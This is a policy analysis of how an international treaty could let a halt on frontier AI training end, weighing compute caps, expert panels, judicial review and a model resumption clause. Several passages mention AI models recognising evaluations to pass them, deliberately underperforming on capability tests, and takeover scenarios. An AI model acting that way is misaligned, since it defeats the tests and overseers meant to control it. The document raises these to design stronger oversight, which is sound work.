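Structured elicitation already produces much of this. The survey of 16 Anthropic employees about Claude Opus 4.6 would have done badly under such a review, because the company followed up only with the more worried respondents.

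With such a record and some help from a statistician, judges could see, for example, that 1,000 clean trials are far too few to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 tasks. If the panel had asked for 30,000 trials and evaluators had finished 3,000, the judges could ask why the panel still reached the same conclusion, as the ICJ did in the whaling case. They could also check that the panel had answered the question in the treaty instead of an easier one.

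Judges could not tell whether 0.5% was the right estimate. In the imaginary panel of nine, one member put the chance of catastrophe at 0.5% and another at 12%. Both might have coherent reasons and respectable evidence, so judges who followed the WTO's approach would have to uphold a panel that adopted either figure, even though under a 1% limit 0.5% would end the halt and 12% would prolong it. They could demand an explanation for using the median instead of the mean, but there are good arguments for each. They would also not be competent to decide how much risk is worth accepting, unless the treaty had already fixed a limit. If they overturned a panel's decision, the panel could reach the same decision again with better reasons.

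Confidential evidence would be another obstacle. An AI developer might show the panel its unreleased models but refuse to show them to foreign judges, much as the United States and Canada withheld their assessments of MGA. A resumption treaty could let judges inspect secret evidence in private and infer that anything a company or government withheld was unfavorable to it.

A numerical threshold would leave less to dispute before a tribunal. If the treaty allowed training to resume at a score of 99%, judges could check the score by having the test rerun. But if the model had passed because it recognised the test, the judges might have no legal ground for refusing, since the score was all the treaty required. With an expert determination, they could ask whether the panel had considered this possibility and send the finding back if it hadn't.

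### Slow courts and missing judges

New Zealand's case against Australia over apples took almost three years from the creation of the tribunal to the Appellate Body's report, and Australia then had until August 2011 to comply. The whaling case took nearly four years, and Australia did not ask for an interim order, so Japan hunted for four more seasons. An AI company could finish a training run long before judges working at that speed reached a decision. A resumption treaty would therefore have to suspend the panel's decision during an appeal. It would also need a short deadline for the appeal, or any government could prolong the halt by suing. Reviewing a written record can be fairly quick. In the apples case, the Appellate Body reported less than four months after the first-instance tribunal did.

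The judges also need the parties' consent. The United States and China do not accept the ICJ's general jurisdiction, so they would have to agree to judicial review in the AI treaty itself. Governments can withdraw consent. In 2015, shortly before starting its new Antarctic hunt, Japan excluded disputes about living resources of the sea from the cases it would let the ICJ hear.

The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. It needs three members for each case (in the apples case, they came from China, the United States and Japan), and the United States, which complained that the body had exceeded its powers, blocked new appointments until too few members were left. A government that loses before a first-instance tribunal can now stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body with no members. China, the EU and others have agreed to use arbitrators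 for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them. An AI treaty could guard against empty seats by keeping judges in office until their successors arrive, or by letting an outside authority fill any vacancy that the parties leave open for more than a few weeks.

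## How can a test be revised without losing its force?

A resumption test that nobody can change will probably become wrong as the science advances. But if governments can change it whenever they dislike the result, it stops binding them, and laboratories can't plan around it. Even a number that nobody changes can lose its force, and the compute cap is the clearest example.

### A cap that loosens by itself

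As algorithms improve, a fixed compute cap allows more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement. At that rate, a run at their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would match a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, about nine times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

The true rate could be much lower or higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, from a 2024 study. In February 2026, Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, guessed about 10, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between 2 and 50, and called the evidence "pretty shoddy". Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, replied with 1.6, holding data and model size fixed. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly developers learn to match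 existing models more cheaply. Over three years, these differences become enormous:

| Yearly improvement | What a 10²⁴ FLOP run in three years would match today | Cap needed by then to keep capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (Gundlach) | 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 3× (Scher and colleagues) | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP |
| 10× (Ho) | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP |
| 60× (MIRI) | 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |

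A cap might loosen more slowly than past trends suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more in larger training runs. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In an experiment that Ho describes, it was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If a cap stopped runs from growing, developers would get no further gains of this kind. But Ho thinks better training data also explains much of the progress, and a cap would not stop data from improving. For example, developers could still train small models on the outputs of larger ones built before the pause. In one early case, this method preserved 97% of the larger model's capabilities for about 3% of the compute.

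The treaty could include a schedule that lowers the cap threefold every year. After three years, the cap would be 6.6 times stricter than intended if the true rate were 1.6, and 37 times too loose if it were 10. Inspectors would also have to watch smaller groups of chips as the cap fell. Barnett expects compute limits to become unworkable if a single consumer chip can train a dangerous model.

A veto under the MIRI draft also affects the cap and the resumption test differently. If the United States or China vetoes a lower cap, the cap stays the same but the halt gets looser. If either vetoes a change to the resumption test, training stays halted, even if the old test has become impossible to pass for reasons unrelated to safety. Drafters therefore need to decide separately what happens to each number when governments can't agree.

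### Changing the number without a new treaty

Lawmakers have found several ways to keep a number up to date. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, but lets the agency set the limits for common pollutants. The EPA is supposed to review these limits every five years, with advice from a seven-member scientific committee. In 1997 it set an annual limit for fine particles of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. Its next three reviews took six to nine years each, ending in 2006, 2012 and 2020. In 2006 it kept the limit at 15 although the committee had advised a lower one, and a court later told it to reconsider. It lowered the limit to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024, but in November 2025, under a new president, it asked a court to strike down the 2024 limit.

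The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a quicker revision procedure than most treaties. An amendment usually binds only the countries that ratify it, but for chemicals already on the protocol's lists, the parties can agree an "adjustment" that binds all of them without ratification. They start from expert assessments, and any proposal must reach them six months before the meeting. They must try for consensus, but two-thirds of those voting can decide as a last resort. The change takes effect six months after official notice. Adjustments agreed on 29 June 1990 were in force by 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The UN Environment Programme's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018.

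The voting rule matters as much as the speed. At first, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which protected the largest consumers. The parties later replaced this condition with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other parties. With only two members, as in the MIRI draft's initial council, a two-thirds vote requires unanimity. Under Finke's terms, with the NATO states and China as parties, 22 of 33 votes could change the cap over China's objection, and China would be unlikely to accept that rule. If the treaty also required a majority of the non-NATO members, China would regain its veto.

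Parties to the protocol still need a full amendment to control a new chemical. AI would present a similar problem if developers found a dangerous way to improve models without much training compute. Governments could lower the existing compute cap within months, but a limit on something else might take years to ratify.

The EU's AI Act has a similar weakness. Under the act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings extra safety duties. As Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, the European Commission must keep the criteria in line with the technology. It can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. The act has been in force only since August 2024, so this power has a much shorter track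 record than the Montreal Protocol. Caputo worries that newer "reasoning" models get some of their ability from compute they use while answering, which the phrase "cumulative compute used for training" may not cover. If it doesn't, changing the number would not correct what the threshold measures.

### A formula for catching whales

In 1982 the members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted by a three-quarters majority to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. Under the new paragraph, in the IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, they would assess the effects on whale stocks "by 1990 at the latest" and consider other limits. This is probably the closest precedent for an AI pause designed to end through scientific review, but whaling states are still waiting for the zero limits to be lifted.

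One reason for the whaling halt was that the IWC's scientists could not agree on how many whales there were or how fast they reproduced. After the vote, they spent more than eight years on a formula that would set safe catch limits even if they never had exact figures. Kirkwood and Smith describe how in *Assessing the Precautionary Nature of Fishery Management Strategies*.

The scientists first turned the IWC's aims into numbers. The most important aim was to keep the risk of reducing a stock below 54% of the population its environment could support acceptably low. If a stock appeared to be below that level, whalers could take nothing from it. A formula could try to allow large and stable catches only after meeting this aim. Kirkwood and Smith call the 54% figure essentially arbitrary and very cautious.

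Nobody could experiment on real whales, so the scientists built simulated populations. They gave each one a history of catches and produced survey results with realistic errors. Five candidate formulas then set catch limits for 100 simulated years, at least 100 times for each scenario. The harder trials broke the formulas' assumptions by simulating surveys that consistently overcounted whales, wrong catch records, epidemics, or a deteriorating environment. All five formulas performed satisfactorily, and the IWC chose the best.

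The winning formula lowered the catch limit automatically when the data were less precise. If two stocks had the same estimated size, whalers could take fewer whales from the one with the much less reliable survey. *The Revised Management Procedure Of The International Whaling Commission* (Hammond and Donovan, 2003) explains that when scientists were unsure which whales belonged to which stock, they would divide the ocean into more small areas, each with its own limit, so that whalers couldn't take the whole catch from one vulnerable group.

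Drafters of a resumption test could borrow this method by running a draft through thousands of invented futures, including some where evaluators overestimate safety or companies hide failures, and counting how often it wrongly allows training to resume. This is worth trying because simulations can expose a rule that fails. Kirkwood and Smith describe another fishing strategy that barred any catch with more than a 10% chance of pushing a stock below a danger level, yet in simulations stocks often fell below that level anyway. However, biologists know roughly how whale populations grow, whereas nobody can simulate how a much more capable AI system would behave, so the results would depend heavily on what the drafters imagined.

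### Why the catch limits stayed at zero

The IWC's scientific committee backed the formula unanimously, but in 1993 the member governments declined to adopt it, though doing so would not have committed anyone to resume whaling. The committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned and said the reasons were "nothing to do with science, they were political", according to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*. A letter in the same newspaper, *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, objected that nobody outside the committee had yet shown that its simulations were right.

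The following year the governments accepted the formula, but the IWC's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) barred its use until they had also agreed on inspections and other arrangements. They had some reason for this, because a formula that relies on catch records can't protect whales from fleets that falsify them, and they had just learned that the Soviet Union had greatly under-reported its catches.

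The remaining arrangements took up the next twelve years. The IWC's *The 'moratorium'* describes repeated meetings on observers, vessel tracking, DNA registers, animal welfare and who would pay. In 2004 the chairman proposed a package under which the ban would end on a set date, with whaling at first allowed only in national waters. Some governments objected to any link between the new rules and an end to the ban. In 2005 Japan put its own package to a vote. It needed a three-quarters majority but got 23 votes in favour and 29 against, with 5 abstentions. By 2006 the talks were at an impasse.

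Some governments would not have accepted any commercial catch limit above zero. In *The International Whaling Commission*, the UK Government says it opposes all whaling except limited subsistence hunting by aboriginal peoples, so a formula for sustainable commercial catches could not have met its objection. In *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, Alberts (2026) reports that a resolution to reopen the question of the ban, now 40 years old, was withdrawn in October 2026 on the last day of a meeting in Tasmania.

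So governments have to act on a finished number only if they have bound themselves to do so. In 1982 the IWC's members promised only to "consider" new limits. The MIRI draft is looser still, because its conditions "may include" a list of safety achievements. A government that feared mass unemployment or a rival's power could accept every safety result and still vote to keep training halted. It might be right to do so, but companies that had spent years working towards the safety test would feel misled.

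The same commission has made a decision depend on a scientific finding where its members agreed on the purpose. The IWC's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* sets out a 2018 arrangement under which aboriginal catch limits renew automatically every six years from 2026 if, among other conditions, the scientists advise that the limits will not harm the stock. An AI treaty could likewise raise the cap automatically after a favourable finding unless governments voted to block the increase.

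Since Japan left the IWC in 2019, its Fisheries Agency has published commercial catch limits that it says follow the catch formula. A government that left an AI agreement could similarly announce that it had passed the agreed test, without anyone else being able to check.

### The same words, applied differently

The meaning of a worded standard can also change while its text stays the same. The FDA announced the change when it began to accept one trial instead of two as "substantial evidence", but a panel that judged whether each training run was "acceptably safe" could loosen its standard without noticing. If it approved each new run whose risk was at most 20% higher than the last one's, ten approvals could raise a risk of 0.1% to about 0.6% without any single decision looking reckless.

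Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, early shuttle flights had returned safely even though hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in their rocket joints. Engineers had designed the joints to prevent this damage, but managers gradually came to treat some of it as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this the normalization of deviance. An AI panel that had approved several runs without a catastrophe could make the same mistake.

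Standards can also tighten. In experiments published in 2018, David Levari and colleagues asked people to pick out blue dots from a series of blue and purple ones. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call purple dots blue. Their judgments shifted in a similar way when they were asked to identify unethical research proposals and those became rarer. If safety methods improved and serious failures became rare, a panel might start treating minor failures as serious, and the halt could continue indefinitely.

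Governments could check whether a panel's standard has drifted by mixing old cases into its work, with the dates and decisions removed. If the members approved a training run that an earlier panel had rejected on the same evidence, the standard had probably loosened. Governments would have to keep sufficiently detailed files and choose cases that the members wouldn't recognise. Drift in a compute cap is easier to notice, since researchers can estimate how much more capable models of the same size have become.

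### How each safeguard could be abused

An expiry date forces governments to review a test, but it favours whoever gains if they fail to agree. Under Finke's terms, a state that wants to resume training can obstruct the talks on conditions and then refuse to extend the halt. Drafters could reverse this by making permissions expire instead. If every increase in the cap lapsed after two years, a state that wanted the halt back would only have to refuse renewal, and it could also demand unrelated concessions in exchange for its vote.

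Officials can weaken a scheduled review by missing the deadline, as the EPA did, by accepting the result and then asking for something more, as the IWC did, or by replacing the reviewers. New administrations dismissed the EPA's entire scientific committee in 2021 and again in 2025. Staggered terms, with each government appointing only some of the members, would make that harder. Reviewing narrow questions also helps. In 2007 the Montreal Protocol's parties set dates for reconsidering particular exemptions. They adjusted the controls in 2018, after their technical panel reported that laboratories and fire protection still needed small amounts of some chemicals.

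Governments could also weaken a test when they replace a benchmark that no longer distinguishes between systems. A state that expects its company to fail the old test could claim that the test is flawed and propose an easier one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts different benchmarks on a single scale of capability, which would make such a switch easier to spot. If models that score 90% on the old test typically score 60% on the new one, the passing mark should fall from 90% to about 60%. This works only if enough models have taken both tests, and the shared scale measures capability, not safety. Governments could also agree to run both tests for a year, and to set the new passing mark before any company that wants to resume has taken the new test.

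Requiring a supermajority to change a test protects it from sudden shifts in opinion, but also makes its mistakes harder to correct. A state can try to get around the requirement by recruiting friendly members. Campaign Whale's *A Nasty Business* (2018), from a group that opposes whaling, alleges that Japan used foreign aid to recruit countries to the IWC. Under a three-quarters rule, recruits are far more useful for blocking a change than for passing one. With 29 governments opposed in 2005, Japan would have needed 87 votes in favour, 64 more than it had, while 14 of the 52 governments that voted for or against could have blocked any proposal.

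## How can numbers and judgment be combined?

A treaty can use both a number and a panel, so that each has a chance to catch the other's mistakes. There are at least four ways to build such a hybrid test:

- *A floor, then a decision.* Models must reach fixed scores before the panel may consider lifting the halt, and the panel can still refuse.
- *A presumption.* Once models reach the scores, training resumes unless the panel finds good evidence that the scores are misleading.
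- *A bounded decision.* The panel decides, but within fixed limits, such as a minimum wait or a maximum increase in the compute cap.
- *A limit on estimated risk.* The treaty sets the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe, and experts estimate whether training would exceed it.

The EU's presumption that models above 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk works in a similar way, though it imposes duties and doesn't lift a halt. Developers may contest it, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold and can send its counterarguments at the same time. The burden of proof is on the developer, and showing that safeguards reduce the risk isn't enough. Officials then judge the evidence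 using criteria that Technology's Legal Edge calls "qualitative and discretionary". *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends compute for roughly this purpose, as a first filter to identify which models regulators should examine more closely.

### What a second check is worth

Suppose a test wrongly passes 10% of unsafe systems and a panel wrongly passes 20%. If the treaty requires both to approve and their errors are independent, only 2% of unsafe systems get through (0.1 × 0.2). However, requiring both also holds back more safe systems. If the test wrongly rejects 10% of safe systems and the panel wrongly rejects 20%, also independently, 28% of safe systems are held back (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). The panel adds no protection if it simply follows the test score, because 10% of unsafe systems still get through.

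| Form of test | Unsafe systems that pass | Safe systems held back | How many times likelier a safe system is to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 10% | 10% | 9 |
| Panel alone | 20% | 20% | 4 |
| Both required, independent errors | 2% | 28% | 36 |
| Both required, panel follows the score | 10% | 10% | 9 |
| Score creates a presumption | 5% | 14.5% | 17 |
| Either one is enough, independent errors | 28% | 2% | 3.5 |

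The presumption row assumes that the panel finds strong evidence against half of the unsafe systems that pass the test, and wrongly thinks it has found such evidence against 5% of the safe ones.

Whether to add the second check depends on how much worse a false resumption is than a false hold. If 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe, the score alone passes 10 unsafe systems and holds back 90 safe ones. Adding an independent panel reduces the unsafe systems passed to 2 but raises the safe systems held back to 252. The panel therefore adds about 20 false holds for each false resumption it prevents, which is worthwhile if a false resumption is hundreds of times worse.

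The remaining risk may be too high even when a system passes both checks. Someone who initially put the chance that a system was unsafe at 10% would lower it to about 1.2% after a good score, and to about 0.3% after the panel also approved. To reach 0.1%, the evidence would have to favour safety by 111 to 1, but the two checks together favour it by only 36 to 1.

### Why both checks can fail together

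Independent errors are the best case. If the panel approves half of the unsafe systems that pass the test, instead of a fifth, 5% of all unsafe systems get through.

Panel members who have already seen a good benchmark score may look less hard for problems. They may also rely on the same evidence as the benchmark. A model that recognises evaluations could behave well both on the benchmark and in the panel's own experiments, and if a company hides an incident, neither check will take it into account. If the people who designed the benchmark sit on the panel, they are unlikely to notice what they left out of it. Companies can also try to influence both checks at once. The AI Futures Project expects them to try to game whatever measure of capability regulators adopt, and to press risk assessors to conclude that their AI isn't dangerous.

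Governments can reduce some of this overlap by having panel members record their estimates before they see the scores. Members could then revise their estimates once, giving reasons, so that they can still ask about an odd result. The panel should also use evidence that the test doesn't, such as incident logs, interviews with employees and records of how the company trained its models. To catch models that deliberately underperform on capability tests, the AI Futures Project suggests training them further on the kind of task in the test, which should bring out hidden abilities. It would also have AI auditors search a company's research for signs that the company had trained a model to underperform.

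Governments could measure the remaining overlap by giving the panel dossiers on models that researchers had deliberately made unsafe but that still passed the test. If the panel approved about 20% of them, its errors would be roughly independent of the test's. If it approved 60%, then 6% of unsafe systems would get through both checks. Deliberately unsafe models might be easier to spot than naturally unsafe ones, so even a good result would call for some caution.

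### A ceiling of 1% a month

The AI Futures Project's August proposal sets a numerical limit on a risk that experts estimate. Several outside assessors with an employee's level of access to each company would estimate the existential risk (human extinction or the permanent loss of human control) from its activities over a coming period. A weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every company, would have to stay below a ceiling. The project's example is 1% per company per month.

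It arrives at that figure by working backwards. In its example, assessors expect 18 months to pass between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top experts at almost everything. At full speed, they put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75%. They think regulation could cut this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and if each carries a 1% risk, the total is

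1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%.

The project itself calls this "enormously high" and contrasts it with the aircraft limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. The ceiling reflects what one country might achieve during a race, so it is a poor model for a test that all the main competitors agree to. To keep the total below 1% over the same 54 company-months, states would need a monthly ceiling of about 0.019%, or 1 in 5,400.

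A ceiling for each company also doesn't limit the total risk. With five companies instead of three, the risk over 18 months rises from 42% to 60%. A treaty could instead set one risk budget for everyone, though the companies and their governments would then compete for shares of it. Errors in the estimates also compound. If assessors report 1% when the true figure is 2%, the total for three companies is 66%, not 42%.

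An average can also hide an alarming estimate. If three equally weighted assessors estimate 0.1%, 0.2% and 2.4%, the average is 0.9%, so the company may continue even though one estimate is far over the limit. Cooke's weights could give more influence to assessors who forecast well, but nobody knows which seed questions would identify them.

Assessors would also have to agree on what they were estimating. According to the project, an AI takeover would probably happen in many steps. A late marker, such as a billion deaths, might come after governments had lost the power to respond. An earlier one, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's own data centre, leaves more time but is vaguer and harder to agree on. The project also notes that METR's recent risk report, an example of the outside assessments companies already allow, contains no numerical estimates of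 risk.

### A waiting period that officials can lengthen

Amodei's November proposal would limit an agency's judgment by setting a minimum wait. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later models. In the passage that Lifland quotes, the wait is "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could increase it substantially. The passage gives the agency no power to shorten the wait, so a company that captured the agency could prevent an extension but could not avoid the minimum wait. The passage also doesn't specify what the agency would have to find before extending the wait.

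The wait would slow AI progress less than its length might suggest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they are not independent. For comparison, Larsen and Dean estimate that their 15% compute cap would gain about a year.

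Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that this is much shorter than the period Amodei recommends and that the company may lengthen it over time. In Gould and Bostock's analysis, 14 days would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

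A waiting period also ends regardless of what the tests have found, unless somebody intervenes. It is most useful for guaranteeing that evaluators have time to work before a decision. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how one could work. The period begins when a developer files a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. Until it ends, the company may use that version only for safety testing. The period would initially last 10 days and could rise to 90, because some problems in more capable models take longer to appear. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, and a higher body would later confirm or revoke the decision.

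The hash would also be useful in a treaty. China could check both that an American company had used the version evaluators tested and when the clock had started, without seeing the model.

### Rising thresholds and a board

*Compute Thresholds*, a 2023 post by the researcher David A. Dalrymple, combines several of these forms. Above a lower limit, the Frontier threshold, inspectors must oversee a training run and may pause it at any time if the model looks too dangerous for the precautions in place. Above a higher limit, the Horizon threshold, training is forbidden unless the developer's safety case convinces a supermajority of an international expert board and the representatives of every party also agree.

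Both thresholds rise slightly every day on a published schedule, to avoid the sudden jump in capabilities that could follow the end of a pause. If someone discovers a way to train models with less compute, the board can vote to lower the thresholds through a fast procedure. The size of a run includes the compute used to train any earlier model that supplied its starting weights or some of its training data, unless that model dates from before September 2021. This would stop developers from avoiding the limit by training a small model on a large one's outputs.

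A threshold that rose by 0.1% a day would be 44% higher after a year. If algorithms also improved threefold in that time, the most capable run allowed would be equivalent to a run 4.3 times the size of today's threshold. The threshold would have to fall by about 0.3% a day to offset the better algorithms.

If the board deadlocked, the limits below the Horizon threshold would keep rising because nobody had voted to lower them, which could lead to false resumptions. Above the threshold, nothing could proceed, which could lead to false holds. The board would have the most to do below the threshold, where inaction would be most dangerous, because it would have to notice each important discovery and agree on a response while the scheduled increases continued.

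### A model clause

A resumption clause could combine a score, a panel and fixed limits on what the panel may do. The figures here are placeholders:

1. The compute cap stays in force until the Agency raises it under this article.
2. The Agency raises the cap to three times its current level if both of these conditions hold: (a) independent evaluators report that the tested models reached every score in Annex A, on tasks new to their developers; and (b) at least six of the nine panel members estimate that training up to the new cap has less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, as Annex B defines it.
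3. Members record their estimates and reasons before they see the scores, and may revise them once afterwards.
4. The panel may not waive a missed score. Seven members may declare a test faulty after an audit of passed and failed tasks alike. The evaluators then replace the test and repeat it.
5. An empty seat, an abstention or a missed deadline counts as a vote to keep the cap.
6. At least 12 months must pass between increases.
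7. Any three members may restore the previous cap for 90 days, during which developers suspend models trained above it. The previous cap then stays in force unless six members renew their finding under paragraph 2(b).

Paragraph 2 says "both" because the first-instance tribunal in *Korea – Radionuclides* had in effect checked only the condition with a number in it.

The models reach every score, but the nine members are divided. Their estimates match the imaginary panel's, with five below 1% and four from 2% to 20%. The clause requires six below 1%, so the cap stays the same. A treaty that used the panel's median would have raised the cap.

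The written reasons then show what to do next. If the member at 2% is worried about a particular safeguard, evaluators can test it and the panel can vote again. The member might also accept a smaller increase, so drafters could let the panel approve any increase of up to threefold. But if the four dissenters think that good behaviour in today's models is no evidence about larger ones, further tests of today's models won't persuade them, and the halt could last for years. Governments that found this intolerable would have to change the clause openly, since they could not ask the panel to give a number it didn't believe.

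**The experts are satisfied, but the best model misses a required score.** All nine members estimate less than 1%. Annex A requires models to pass 99% of 1,000 tasks, but the best model passes only 982. The panel finds that nine of the 18 failed tasks were broken. Without them, the model passes 982 of 991 tasks, or 99.1%, which would be enough.

This correction is biased because nobody has checked the tasks the model passed. If an audit finds that 150 of the passed tasks were also broken, perhaps because they accepted any answer, the model has passed 832 of 841 sound tasks. That is 98.9%, which is too low. Paragraph 4 therefore requires auditors to examine passes as well as failures, and requires a new test even if the corrected score would be high enough. This might make a safe system wait several more months. The alternative is to let a confident panel overrule the score, but that would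 remove the second check whenever the panel and the score disagreed.

### Who breaks a tie?

A chair with a casting vote could break a tie on the panel, but governments would then fight over who appointed the chair. A tribunal could send back a badly reasoned finding but could not say which estimate was right. Heads of government have the best claim to decide how much risk to accept, but if the leaders of the United States and China disagreed, the decision would still be deadlocked.

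The clause relies on a default instead, and a tie keeps the cap in place. Finke's five-year design does the opposite, letting the halt lapse if the parties can't agree. Irving gives a reason to write some default into the text. He argues that companies that promise to pause only if others do must act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which companies tend not to do. Governments may be no better at this, but with a default they at least know what happens while they hesitate.

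A default also gives the side it favors a reason to obstruct. Under paragraph 5, a government that wanted a longer halt could refuse to fill its seats on the panel. With two seats empty, six of the remaining seven members would have to agree. If the parties could agree on an outside authority, it could fill the empty seats, as it could on a tribunal. The AI Futures Project expects the United States and China to have more trouble agreeing on auditors than the American government would have choosing them alone.

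### Raising the cap in stages, and lowering it again

Starting from a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, passing 10²⁶ would take five threefold increases and, under paragraph 6, at least four years. At each stage, evaluators could study new models and compare the panel's forecasts with what those models did. The first stage should be small enough that states could cope if the panel were wrong. The AI Futures Project recommends a similar approach to setting a minimum share of compute for safety research. The minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capabilities, and rise to perhaps 25% once the rules worked.

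Five increases that each carried just under a 1% risk would together carry almost 5%, so to keep the total risk to 1%, a treaty could allow only about 0.2% per increase. The panel would also have to estimate the risk of what developers could build with next year's methods. If algorithms became three times as efficient between increases, tripling the cap would allow training runs equivalent to nine times the old limit.

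Lowering the cap should be easier than raising it, because an unnecessary reversal does much less harm than a late one. But false alarms would be common if a single member could order a reversal. If each of the nine members had an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 37%, while the chance of three or more members doing so would be under 1%. Requiring three members would also stop one government's appointee from suspending training alone, though two governments with enough appointees between them could still do it.

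States also can't reverse as much as the clause implies. Inspectors can stop a training run and suspend a model within hours, but they can't recall stolen weights or make researchers forget a better algorithm. Before each increase, the panel would therefore need to check how well developers protect their models and methods, and include the chance of theft in its estimate. A company with excellent scores could fail under paragraph 2(b) solely because of poor security.
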